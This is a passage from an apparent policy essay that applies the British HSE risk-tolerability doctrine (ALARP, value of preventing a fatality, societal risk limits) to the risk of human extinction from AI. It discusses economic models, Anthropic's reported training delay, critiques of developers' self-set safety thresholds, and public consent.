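HSE's criterion allows a chance of up to 200 in a million for accidents that kill 50 or more people. Northside exceeds this, so its risk is intolerable. Southside's three chances add up to exactly 200 in a million, so it just meets the criterion. It also just meets it at 500 and 5,000 deaths if the criterion is extended by a line with a slope of −1. But Northside would kill one person every 80 years on average, and Southside would kill one every 36 years. The plant expected to kill fewer people fails because the verdict depends only on the point where a plant's curve is highest relative to the line. Analysts could rank plants by how far their curves exceed the line at that point, but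 the ranking would still leave out the rest of each curve.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise "expected disutility", or average harm. An analyst decides how bad each size of accident would be, multiplies this by the accident's probability and adds up the results. This avoids the inconsistency in the example, but someone still has to decide how much worse it is to lose 8 billion people than to lose 50, as they did implicitly when choosing the slope of the line.

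Regulators also have to decide what a limit on large accidents applies to. HSE applies its criterion to a single industrial activity, such as all of one company's chemical units on a site, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Its nuclear experts found this decision harder. In 1988, they suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for an entire programme of modern reactors. By 1992, HSE had concluded that it was difficult or impossible to say how many reactors would be too many, and applied a limit to each plant instead.

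AI regulators would face the same choice between judging each model and judging the industry. If 100 models each just met a limit of 1.25 in a trillion, their combined risk could be 100 times that limit. Developers make this worse when they measure only the risk a model adds to what already exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each addition looks small against a rising baseline while the total risk grows unnoticed. A limit on extinction risk would make most sense for the industry as a whole, since every model exposes the same 8 billion people.

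### Do people mind large accidents more?

The case for a slope steeper than −1 rests partly on the belief that the public particularly dreads disasters. HSE-commissioned research on how people value protection from different causes of death gives this belief only limited support. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reports two studies of public attitudes and a literature review.

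In one study, 78 people in small groups chose between increases in two risks to themselves. They made each choice twice, once knowing only the size of the risks and once also knowing the causes of death. The difference between the two answers showed how much they dreaded each cause. They clearly dreaded murder, drowning, train accidents and fires in public places. But these deaths are also unlikely, and people care less about reducing a risk that is already small. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so the researchers recommended the same value of preventing a fatality (VPF) for all the causes they studied.

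The other study asked people to set priorities as citizens rather than think of their own safety. Respondents gave more weight to victims under 40, to deaths after long suffering, and to deaths that were somebody else's fault. They also put rail passengers well ahead of car drivers, but the questions described the drivers as at fault. When the researchers used their model to remove that difference, preventing a rail death was worth only 1.16 times as much as preventing a death in a car. Some of the apparent dread of train crashes may therefore be a judgement about blame.

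In their review of the literature, Chilton and colleagues suggest that the scale of an accident may matter to people as citizens but matter less when they think about themselves. That is plausible for a train crash, since a passenger who dies loses just as much whether or not 50 others die too. But this evidence doesn't show how people would value preventing extinction. The citizens' study covered preventing between 10 and 50 deaths, and in every case many people would have survived to mourn the victims, look after their children and learn from the accident. The findings weaken the case for a steep line between 50 deaths and 500, but most of the reasons for treating the death of everyone as a special case are different.

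### People without a share in the benefits

One of those reasons is that many of the people at risk would gain little or nothing from the technology. HSE's limit for the public is meant for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE accepts that the burden can be uneven, as with a dam that endangers people nearby but mainly benefits people further away. Both groups belong to the same society, which can compensate those nearby or decide to build elsewhere. A farmer without electricity in a country with no AI industry would also be exposed to an extinction risk from AI, but no British calculation of society's interest would include that farmer's gains or losses.

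HSE's writings on nuclear power contain a small example of the same problem. An accident at some French reactors could in principle affect southern Britain. When HSE considered the total risk from British reactors, it said it could not include estimates for the French ones. It described their risk as one that "exists and is accepted", though nobody had asked people in Kent or Sussex whether they accepted it. Most of the world is in the same position with AI, because a few companies in a few countries build the most capable models.

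### People who are not yet born

The doctrine covers future generations more fully, because some radioactive waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. Economists normally give less weight to harm in the distant future, but HSE said that doing so for health effects over such long periods raises ethical problems. Since the early days of civil nuclear power, the policy has been to protect people in the foreseeable future to at least the same standard as people today. In R2P2, HSE also listed threats to future generations among the features that make people want strict regulation, but admitted there was no agreed weight for irreversible effects on them.

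That policy was designed for waste, which harms people who will be alive at the time. Extinction would prevent future people from existing, and protecting each generation equally doesn't rule that out. Suppose the yearly chance of extinction stays at 1 in 10,000. Everyone alive in any year then has the same protection as people now, so the policy seems to be satisfied. But humanity would have only about a 37% chance of lasting another 10,000 years, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 100,000.

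Kent counts the future people who would never be born. If about 10 billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives. Including them would tighten Kent's limit from 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 10²² a year. Kent cites the British radiation policy in support of valuing future people equally, but the policy supports this less than it seems to, because it protects whoever is alive in the future and leaves open whether it would be bad if nobody were. Kent concedes that it is unclear who would bear the loss if future people were never born. Kent also asks readers whether it would be far worse to kill everyone than to kill almost everyone and leave the planet habitable. People who answer yes must think that future lives matter a great deal, because the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same.

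Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, starts instead from three duties that people alive today might owe their successors: to treat them fairly, to let humanity complete its unfinished business, and to keep their options open. All three lead to an acceptable extinction risk of 1 in 10²⁰ or lower. Someone who rejects any duty to create future people can ignore these numbers, but would still have to accept or rebut the figure of 1.25 in a trillion, which is based only on people alive today.

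### Are "societal concerns" guidance or a label?

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that HSE never meant the individual limits to decide a case like this, since they "rarely bite" and wider public concerns often determine whether a risk is tolerable. HSE calls these "societal concerns" and puts them on the vertical axis of its triangle together with individual risk, so a hazard can be intolerable even if the risk to each person is low.

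The features that HSE associates with societal concerns include many deaths in one event, a threat that people find hard to judge intuitively, an uneven spread of risks and benefits, irreversible consequences and danger to future generations. An extinction risk from AI has all of them, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks the doctrine would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction.

HSE's definition of societal concerns fits extinction less well. HSE says these concerns arise from hazards that, if realised, could damage the institutions responsible for protecting people, such as Parliament or the government of the day, or provoke a social and political response. Extinction would leave no Parliament to discredit and no public to respond. The definition makes sense for extinction only if regulators consider how people react to the prospect of it, and that reaction may be weak if the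 danger is unfamiliar or the public has heard little about it.

The larger difficulty is that, once a hazard has qualified as a societal concern, HSE has no general method for deciding how serious the concern must be before the risk becomes intolerable. HSE has turned societal concerns into usable rules in a few areas, such as the planning rule for supermarkets and the 50-death criterion. It can also respond with stricter guidance, regulations or a licensing system. Bans on these grounds are rare, but HSE describes one, the rule against employing people under 18 in certain work with lead. Chilton and colleagues call the concept of societal concern "somewhat elusive and nebulous", although they think careful analysts could include parts of it, such as extra weight for children's wellbeing, in a cost-benefit analysis.

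Applying "societal concerns" to AI therefore means a regulator should not rely on individual risk and should be stricter than the individual limit. The concept doesn't specify how much stricter, and the possible limits in the table span many orders of magnitude, so somebody has to choose a rule, as ministers did for Canvey Island.

The developer would not have to make that choice under British practice. HSE makes a duty holder responsible for societal concerns only by requiring it to carry out the measures the regulator has laid down. A chemical company can concentrate on its own plant because HSE has already considered the wider danger. If AI developers divided responsibility the same way without a regulator, nobody would be responsible for societal concerns, the part of the doctrine that matters most for a global catastrophe.

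Developers' own frameworks tend not to state how much risk the company would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for this omission and recommends stating a maximum for both probability and severity, with severity measured in terms such as economic damage or lives lost. Including severity is essential because a company could keep each person's yearly risk within a promised limit and still expose everyone to the same catastrophe.

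## Does weighing cost against risk make sense when the harm is global and irreversible?

If a limit on risk covers severity, somebody must decide how bad the end of humanity would be. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety assurance researchers at the University of York, consider a model with even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Risk assessors normally combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and here the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may release the model once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

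That does not work if the severity is infinite. A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction from 1 in a billion to 1 in 2 billion would have an infinite benefit, so no finite cost would be out of proportion to it. Under the *Edwards* test, the developer would have to adopt the safeguard and every other measure that reduced the risk at all, including not building the model.

If extinction is treated as infinitely severe, an assessor also cannot compare options by their expected loss. A 1 in 10 chance of extinction and a 1 in a billion chance both have an infinite expected loss. So does not building AI, if there is any chance that AI would have prevented extinction from another cause. The assessor could still choose the option with the lowest probability of extinction, whatever it cost, but would no longer be weighing cost against risk.

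Feakins and colleagues may be proposing something more modest. They want developers to assess particular hazards in context, and a developer can ask how much each safeguard would help without putting a price on extinction. But the developer will eventually want to stop adding safeguards. To defend that decision on grounds of gross disproportion, it needs a finite value for what is at stake.

### A finite price for everyone

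HSE's value of preventing a fatality (VPF) can be used to put a monetary value on preventing human extinction. At £1 million per life, 8 billion lives come to £8,000 trillion. Multiplying this by a safeguard's reduction in the chance of extinction gives the most that the safeguard could cost and still pass a plain cost-benefit test. HSE's highest rule-of-thumb factor for gross disproportion raises this maximum tenfold.

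| Reduction in the chance of extinction | Maximum cost, plain cost-benefit test | Maximum cost, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £8 trillion | £80 trillion |
| 1 in 8,000 | £1 trillion | £10 trillion |
| 1 in a million | £8 billion | £80 billion |
| 1 in a billion | £8 million | £80 million |
| 1 in a trillion | £8,000 | £80,000 |

ALARP can therefore be very demanding. If a safeguard cut the yearly risk by 1 in a million, a developer might have to spend £80 billion a year on it. A pause in AI development that cost £1 trillion would pass even the plain test if it cut the risk by more than 1 in 8,000. With the factor of 10, a cut of 1 in 80,000 would be enough.

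The answer depends almost entirely on the probability, which experts dispute. Someone who puts the yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 should accept the world spending up to £8 trillion a year to remove it, while someone who puts it at 1 in 10 million should accept at most £800 million a year.

By the same arithmetic, ALARP would add less to a stricter limit. At HSE's individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, removing an extinction risk would be worth £800 billion a year, so ALARP would require a great deal from a developer that had already met the limit. Extending HSE's 50-death criterion to the whole population gives a limit of 1.25 in a trillion a year. Removing a risk of that size would be worth only £10,000 a year, so a regulator who enforced that limit would hardly need ALARP as well.

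### Do lost benefits count as a cost?

Much of the burden of a pause would fall on people waiting for AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

If AI were about to start preventing 1 million deaths a year, a year's pause would cost £1 trillion at HSE's VPF. To be worthwhile, the pause would again have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. But the VPF no longer affects this threshold, because it multiplies both the 1 million deaths the pause would fail to prevent and the 8 billion deaths it would make slightly less likely.

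Under ALARP, a developer may count only its own costs, but when HSE compares options for regulation, it may also count the convenience or choice that consumers would lose if it banned a product. A regulator considering a pause could therefore include delayed cures.

The regulator would also have to decide whether to apply the factor of 10 to delayed cures. If it treated them as an ordinary cost, a death from delayed medicine would count for a tenth as much as a death caused by AI. HSE's rule on safety measures that increase another risk is a better model, because under it HSE considers the trade-off between the two risks. A delayed cure does not quite fit that rule, since the disease was there already, but the patient dies whether the safety measure creates a risk or prolongs an existing one.

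HSE already accepts that a dangerous technology can make people safer overall. Electricity kills some people every year, but it saves many more by heating and lighting homes and running life-support machines. The comparison helps AI's supporters only up to a point, because an AI catastrophe could also end the benefits of the technology, which an electrical accident does not do.

### What the price leaves out

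One objection is that the VPF prices small changes in risk, not certain death. HSE's figure of £1 million means an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their chance of death by 1 in 100,000.

This objection to the extinction arithmetic is weaker than it seems. A safeguard that cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in a million cuts each person's risk by 1 in a million. At HSE's rate that is worth £1 to each of them, which across 8 billion people gives the £8 billion in the table. The change in each person's risk is well within the range for which HSE uses the VPF. It is more of a stretch to apply a British road-safety figure to people in much poorer countries, who could not pay as much. Using the same figure for everyone is a moral choice to value all lives equally, though an easy one to defend.

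More seriously, the calculation ignores that the deaths would happen together. Someone who pays for a safer road expects that if they died, their children, friends and country would carry on. Adding up what 8 billion people would pay to reduce their own risk therefore leaves out what they would pay for their children, friends and country to survive. In 2001, the Health and Safety Executive doubled the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) for cancer deaths because it thought people would pay more to avoid them, but it had no such multiplier for extinction.

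Cost-benefit analysis also assumes that society continues after the decision. Economists often defend it by pointing out that those who gain could compensate those who lose, and that errors tend to even out over many decisions. If a transport department sets the VPF too low, it can count the deaths and change the figure. HSE's own decision process ends with a review of this kind. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate and no later decisions in which to correct the error.

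Nobody could sue the developer after human extinction. Even in a lesser catastrophe, a company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own financial interest would lead it to take far too little care. These omissions are reasons to set the cost of extinction above £8,000 trillion, which would make ALARP stricter, but they do not show that a finite figure is impossible.

### Harm in the distant future

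Under current Treasury rules, HSE discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year. It also assumes that people value safety more as they grow richer, which lowers the effective rate for safety benefits to 1.5%.

Discounting makes little difference for a catastrophe expected soon. At 1.5% a year, 8 billion deaths ten years from now would count as about £6,900 trillion instead of £8,000 trillion. At 100 years away, the same deaths would count as £1,800 trillion, and at 1,000 years as less than £3 billion, the value of about 2,700 deaths today.

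HSE uses lower rates for benefits more than 30 years away, so its figures would shrink more slowly than these. But at any constant rate above zero, the death of everyone will count for very little if it is far enough in the future. Discounting would remove most of the weight that Kent gave to future people in the collider calculation, without anyone having to argue that those people matter less.

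### The value of waiting

A plain cost-benefit test can also miss the value of keeping options open while one learns more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area. If the owners wait, they can still build once they learn that development is worthwhile, but if they build first and then learn that the land was more valuable wild, they cannot restore it.

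Suppose an AI system would bring £100 trillion of benefits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. If extinction is valued at £8,000 trillion, the expected loss is £8 trillion, and the system passes a plain cost-benefit test with a net benefit of £92 trillion. But suppose a year's delay would cost £1 trillion and give researchers an even chance of discovering any danger in time to prevent it. The delay would halve the expected loss to £4 trillion and raise the net benefit to £95 trillion, which is £3 trillion better than going ahead at once.

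The delay is worthwhile only if people learn something from it. In this example, the researchers need better than a 1 in 8 chance of discovering the danger, and a pause in which nobody studied safety would waste £1 trillion. ALARP can account for the value of learning if the regulator treats waiting as a safety measure. Waiting would then have a benefit of £4 trillion and a cost of £1 trillion, so the developer could not reasonably refuse it.

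Delaying AI can do irreversible harm too, because some patients will die before a cure arrives. But economists have found that irreversibility tends to favour caution. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if its harm is irreversible.

### When the worst case dominates

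Martin Weitzman raised a further problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Some risks have a "fat tail", meaning the chance of a loss falls only slowly as the loss grows. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing £1 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £10 trillion, and so on. Each possibility adds £10 billion to the expected loss. If the series never ends, the total is infinite, and the analyst has the same problem as Feakins and colleagues.

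William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that Weitzman's result holds only under special assumptions, including one about how people value consumption as it approaches zero. Limiting the worst possible loss avoids the infinity. For deaths among people now alive, the limit is 8 billion, or £8,000 trillion at HSE's VPF. Counting future people would make it much higher.

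Even with a limit, the worst case can outweigh everything else. A 1 in 100 chance of a £1 trillion accident adds £10 billion to the expected loss, while a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction adds £80 billion. A developer who examined only the more likely accident would miss most of the expected harm. However, the extinction figure depends on a probability that is harder to estimate.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

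*The AI Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, models an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises his finding that the growth is worth the risk only if people have "near-log utility" or expect AI to lengthen their lives considerably.

Economists use utility to measure how much good something does a person. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of income does the same amount of good, however rich the person is. With other common assumptions, extra income soon does almost no good.

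A simplified example shows how much this matters. In his 2025 paper, Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American at about 180 years of consumption. Spread over 40 years, that makes a year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption. If AI multiplies income by *c*, the utility of a year is 4.5 + ln *c* under the logarithmic assumption. Under the assumption that Jones uses in the 2025 paper, it is 5.5 − 1/*c*, which can never exceed 5.5. A person who cares only about their own lifetime would accept a risk of extinction δ if

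(1 − δ) × (utility of a year with AI) > 4.5

| AI multiplies income by | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, Jones's 2025 assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 17% |
| 100 | 51% | 18% |
| 1 million | 75% | 18% |

Longer lives have a larger effect. If AI did not change incomes but doubled people's remaining years of life, this person would accept a risk of up to 50% under either assumption. Jones also found in the 2024 model that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality, which he called surprising.

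The example makes AI look better than it should because it assumes incomes rise at once and would never have grown without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* extends Jones's 2024 model to allow for growth from sources other than AI and for a pause to work on safety before deploying advanced AI. It finds that allowing for this other growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

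Still, the example illustrates HSE's complaint that a utility test sets no upper bound on risk. A 17% chance of killing everyone is 1,700 times HSE's yearly limit for a member of the public, yet it is acceptable under the calculation because people would be rich if they survived.

In 2025, Jones took it as given that AI would arrive and asked how much society should spend on making it safer. His main case has these assumptions:

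- Without any spending, there is a 1% chance of extinction, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

Under these assumptions, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years on reducing the risk. With American GDP at about $85,000 per person, that is roughly $13,400 per person per year. The spending would reduce the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If society also gave weight to one future generation the size of the present population, the best amount would rise to 29.5% of GDP.

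These numbers are so large because, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the uncertain quantities, with the initial risk ranging from 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs, however, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or the spending did too little to reduce it.

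The model's weakest assumption is how well the spending works. Nobody knows how much AI safety a year's GDP would buy, and in his simulations Jones varies the share of removable risk that this spending would eliminate from 0 to 99%. There may also be too few qualified researchers to use so much money well.

The model does show how much difference gross disproportion could make. Jones finds that, under plain cost-benefit analysis, society should spend nothing if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. But multiplying the benefit of safety by 10 has the same effect in his equation as multiplying the risk by 10, so a society that applied HSE's factor of 10 to a 0.1% risk would spend 15.8% of GDP.

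This question is about how much society should spend, but an ALARP duty would fall on the developer. Jones observes that AI companies' decisions have huge effects on other people, so the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. ALARP would correct some of this inefficiency by making developers pay for safeguards that mainly protect everyone else.

### How the doctrine treats irreversible harm

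HSE normally uses cost-benefit analysis for risks in the tolerable region, but it considers some consequences too extreme to accept at any probability. If extinction is one of them, a credible risk of it belongs in the unacceptable region, where a favourable cost-benefit analysis would not help the developer.

HSE does allow exceptions. It accepts that emergency services may have to briefly take an otherwise intolerable risk to save lives, and that people may tolerate different risks in peace and in war. AI developers could try to use either exception. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which resembles a wartime argument. But a company that spent years racing to build AI would be taking the risk on behalf of everyone, unlike a firefighter, who takes it personally and is out of the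 burning building within minutes.

For hazards in the tolerable region, HSE requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. It also expects people to try to avoid a hazard altogether, for example by substituting a safer process, before they rely on safeguards to control it. Having safeguards does not by itself entitle anyone to continue a dangerous activity.

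Feakins and colleagues recommend the same order for AI. Their example is the knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that a model learns from its training data. They think there is too much data for a developer to remove this knowledge completely, so the developer has to add safeguards and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. HSE's approach suggests also asking whether a narrower model that never had the knowledge could meet the same need.

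Cost is still part of the decision. The United Nations' 1992 statement of the precautionary principle, which HSE quotes, says that uncertainty is no reason to postpone "cost effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Someone has to decide which measures are cost-effective, and a recent decision by Anthropic shows how difficult that can be.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. No particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that training would begin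 in January instead of November. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment.

An ALARP assessment would begin with the cost of the delay. Anthropic loses some of its lead and the work that those employees would otherwise have done, and it may earn revenue from the new model later than planned. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share price rose on the news. An investor might conclude that the company gained overall from the delay. But under HSE's rules, gains from a better commercial reputation do not reduce the cost of a safety measure, so an assessor would ignore the rise in the shares to the extent that reputation explains it.

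The benefit is harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to calculate how far the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. This is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

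The estimate of two or three days covers only one of the delay's possible benefits. It does not measure how much safer the model will be after six weeks of work on security and alignment. If that work prevented a single theft of a dangerous model, it could matter much more than when the next capability arrived.

A pause that delays dangerous capabilities only briefly may also delay useful ones only briefly. If AI were about to prevent 1 million deaths a year, a six-week delay would result in about 115,000 additional deaths, and a delay of two and a half days would result in about 7,000. So critics who say that the pause barely slows AI cannot also say that it deprives the public of six weeks of progress.

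Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve the next. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Repeated short waits could therefore gain more time than one longer pause, although all these estimates depend on a single model of AI progress.

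People also disagree about how much the extra time would help. Amodei believes developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Gould and Bostock quote his view that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a few days' delay achieves very little by itself and might be useful mainly as practice for a longer one.

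Suppose, for illustration, that the six-week delay cost Anthropic £5 billion. At HSE's value of preventing a fatality (VPF), the delay would pass a plain cost-benefit test if it cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 1.6 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, a cut of 1 in 16 million would be enough. No forecast of AI risk is precise enough to show whether the delay achieved either reduction.

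When the evidence is this poor, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. An ALARP regulator would ask Anthropic why it had waited six weeks rather than twelve, and the company would have to show that the cost of waiting six more weeks was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

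## Who may decide that a risk to everyone is tolerable?

Anthropic decided for itself to wait six weeks, and it could lawfully have decided not to wait at all. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, needs a licence before it can start building a power station, and it does not set the limits on the risk it may create. Critics of AI policy object that developers have adopted the doctrine's vocabulary without this outside control, so the companies that create the risk also decide how much of it everyone else must bear.

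### The institutions behind the numbers

In 1992, HSE said final judgements on tolerability were "not matters for experts alone", because people exposed to a danger should have a say. Nobody living near a reactor takes on the risk entirely by choice. People also disagree about the benefits, and some have ethical objections. HSE thought society could settle such questions only through public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes, as it does other disputes over large benefits and drawbacks.

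Several bodies shared this work. Public inquiries examined proposed power stations, and one of them led HSE to adopt a stricter benchmark for new reactors. The Health and Safety Commission, which sat above HSE, included representatives of employers, employees, local authorities and the public. Ministers answered to Parliament for civil nuclear safety. HSE alone issued licences, and the law barred the Commission from instructing it in any particular case, although a minister could do so. HSE ended the document by saying that Parliament and the public, not the regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

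HSE's nuclear inspectors granted a licence only when the design satisfied them. The operator then needed their consent for important steps in construction and commissioning, and to restart a reactor after each routine inspection. Inspectors could order any action they thought necessary. Some requirements applied even if meeting them would put the operator out of business. An operator that neglected its ALARP duty could also end up in court, where HSE's published guidance was likely to be part of the evidence.

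These arrangements were not fully democratic. HSE proposed the numerical limits, and Melchers's complaint that judgements are reached without open agreement applies to much of what inspectors and companies settle between them. But the company did not choose the limit, and somebody outside it could refuse permission.

### Chauncey Starr's division of labour

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped commercialise nuclear power and pioneered probabilistic risk analysis.

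Starr thought the question "How safe is safe enough?" needed both science and politics. Technical experts would estimate the size of a risk, and society's decision-makers would then choose how much of it to tolerate, taking public attitudes and values into account. Khlaaf and Myers West report that Starr believed a technologist's role in a democracy ends with the estimate, and that he saw experts who also make the decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

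Starr also described two ways of valuing harm. On an individual scale, it is worse for one person to be disabled for a year than for 365 people to be disabled for a day each, because each further day harms the victim more than the last. A societal scale adds up the expected harm, which makes the two cases equal. In Starr's account, autocratic governments use the societal scale, while democracies use a mixture of both. Khlaaf and Myers West believe the United States is moving towards the autocratic approach by accepting likely harm to soldiers and civilians to adopt military AI before China does.

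Starr did suggest an upper bound for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. This is roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and HSE later set the same limit for the public. Suggesting a figure is consistent with Starr's division of labour as long as somebody else is free to reject the engineer's figure.

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have kept the terms of safety engineering but changed their meanings. They call this "safety revisionism", and their main example is the safety case. Engineers traditionally set a limit on risk first, then use a safety case to argue that a system meets it in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's framework instead used safety cases to help set the limit. Other proposed safety cases are meant to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe",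 but the proposals don't define the term or specify what probability would be low enough. By comparison, the strictest of the four standard levels for industrial safety functions allows a function to fail between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the times it is needed.

Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about testing. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the term for trying to provoke harmful outputs from a model, often with no particular use in mind. They contrast this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design against requirements for its intended use, rather than certifying vehicles in general.

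They fear that officials will hear familiar words and assume that a system meets familiar standards. They cite the Israeli military's use of language models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications that help it identify targets, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. Weak military standards could then spread to civilian infrastructure, because military and civilian standards influence each other.

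Khlaaf and Myers West blame the loosening of established limits on the ideas that America is in an AI arms race with China and that future AI might threaten human existence. They consider the existential threat speculative and say developers use both ideas to justify rapid adoption. They add that Starr and others worked out limits for nuclear power during an actual arms race, so rivalry with China is a poor excuse for abandoning them.

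This argument is most convincing where AI becomes part of a system that already has a safety standard, such as a weapon or the controls of a power station. It is less convincing about people who fear extinction. Some of them treat the danger as a reason to build AI first, as Amodei did when he argued against a pause, but the MIRI writers, who also fear extinction, want much stricter limits than developers now observe. Most of the evidence Khlaaf and Myers West offer is about military adoption, and it does not show that talk of extinction has weakened any civilian limit.

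Khlaaf and Myers West want governments to enforce the older thresholds wherever AI enters defence or critical infrastructure, and to set new ones for AI democratically. Many of the doctrine's other critics, such as the reliability engineer writing for MIRI, doubt that the older methods fit frontier AI at all, because nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough. Enforcing existing standards would give Khlaaf and Myers West much of what they want, but it would not make those probabilities easier to estimate.

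### Can everyone consent?

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers first. When Häggström was writing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was deciding whether to release GPT-5, and Häggström observes that Altman had asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives might be at risk.

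Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, but Häggström doubts that the same rule can work for a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, a single refusal could block any large project, and technological progress would stop. Without a veto, some people would be exposed to the risk against their will, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that this would not be informed consent, because nobody could opt out.

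Häggström concludes that developers need collective consent instead. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and he says neither condition holds now. HSE had reached a similar position on industrial hazards, accepting that society may tolerate a risk that some of its members would never agree to take. Both positions depend on some kind of public decision.

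Without one, people fall back on personal judgement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person name the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for AI's benefits. He called this number the "Faust parameter" and put his own at 2%. The number is harmless as one person's opinion, but Häggström warns against using it as a rule for releasing models, because every company could apply it to every new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have a less than 50% chance of surviving 35 releases.

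### Limits that developers wrote for themselves

When companies promised at Seoul to define "intolerable" risks, they kept the final choice of thresholds for themselves. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which Google reported in spring 2025 had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google had chosen the threshold, and Google alone judged whether the model had crossed it and decided what to do next. Newman and colleagues compare this with food and medicines, where manufacturers are not allowed to be the only judges of their products' safety. They want governments, academics and civil society groups to help set the thresholds and test models against them.

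The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the frameworks that developers had in force in 2025. Anthropic admitted that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and OpenAI did not explain how it had chosen its own. Elon Musk's company xAI said its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. These figures look more like HSE's limits than the other companies' descriptions do, but xAI did not connect them to any specific way a catastrophe might happen. The institute found no public framework from Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai.

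### What the new laws require

Since then, the European Union and three American states have turned some of the companies' promises into legal duties, but none of them requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model.

| Rules | Main dates | Who sets the tolerable level of risk | Who can refuse permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear licensing | Doctrine published 1988, revised 1992 | HSE, after public comment and inquiries | The nuclear regulator |
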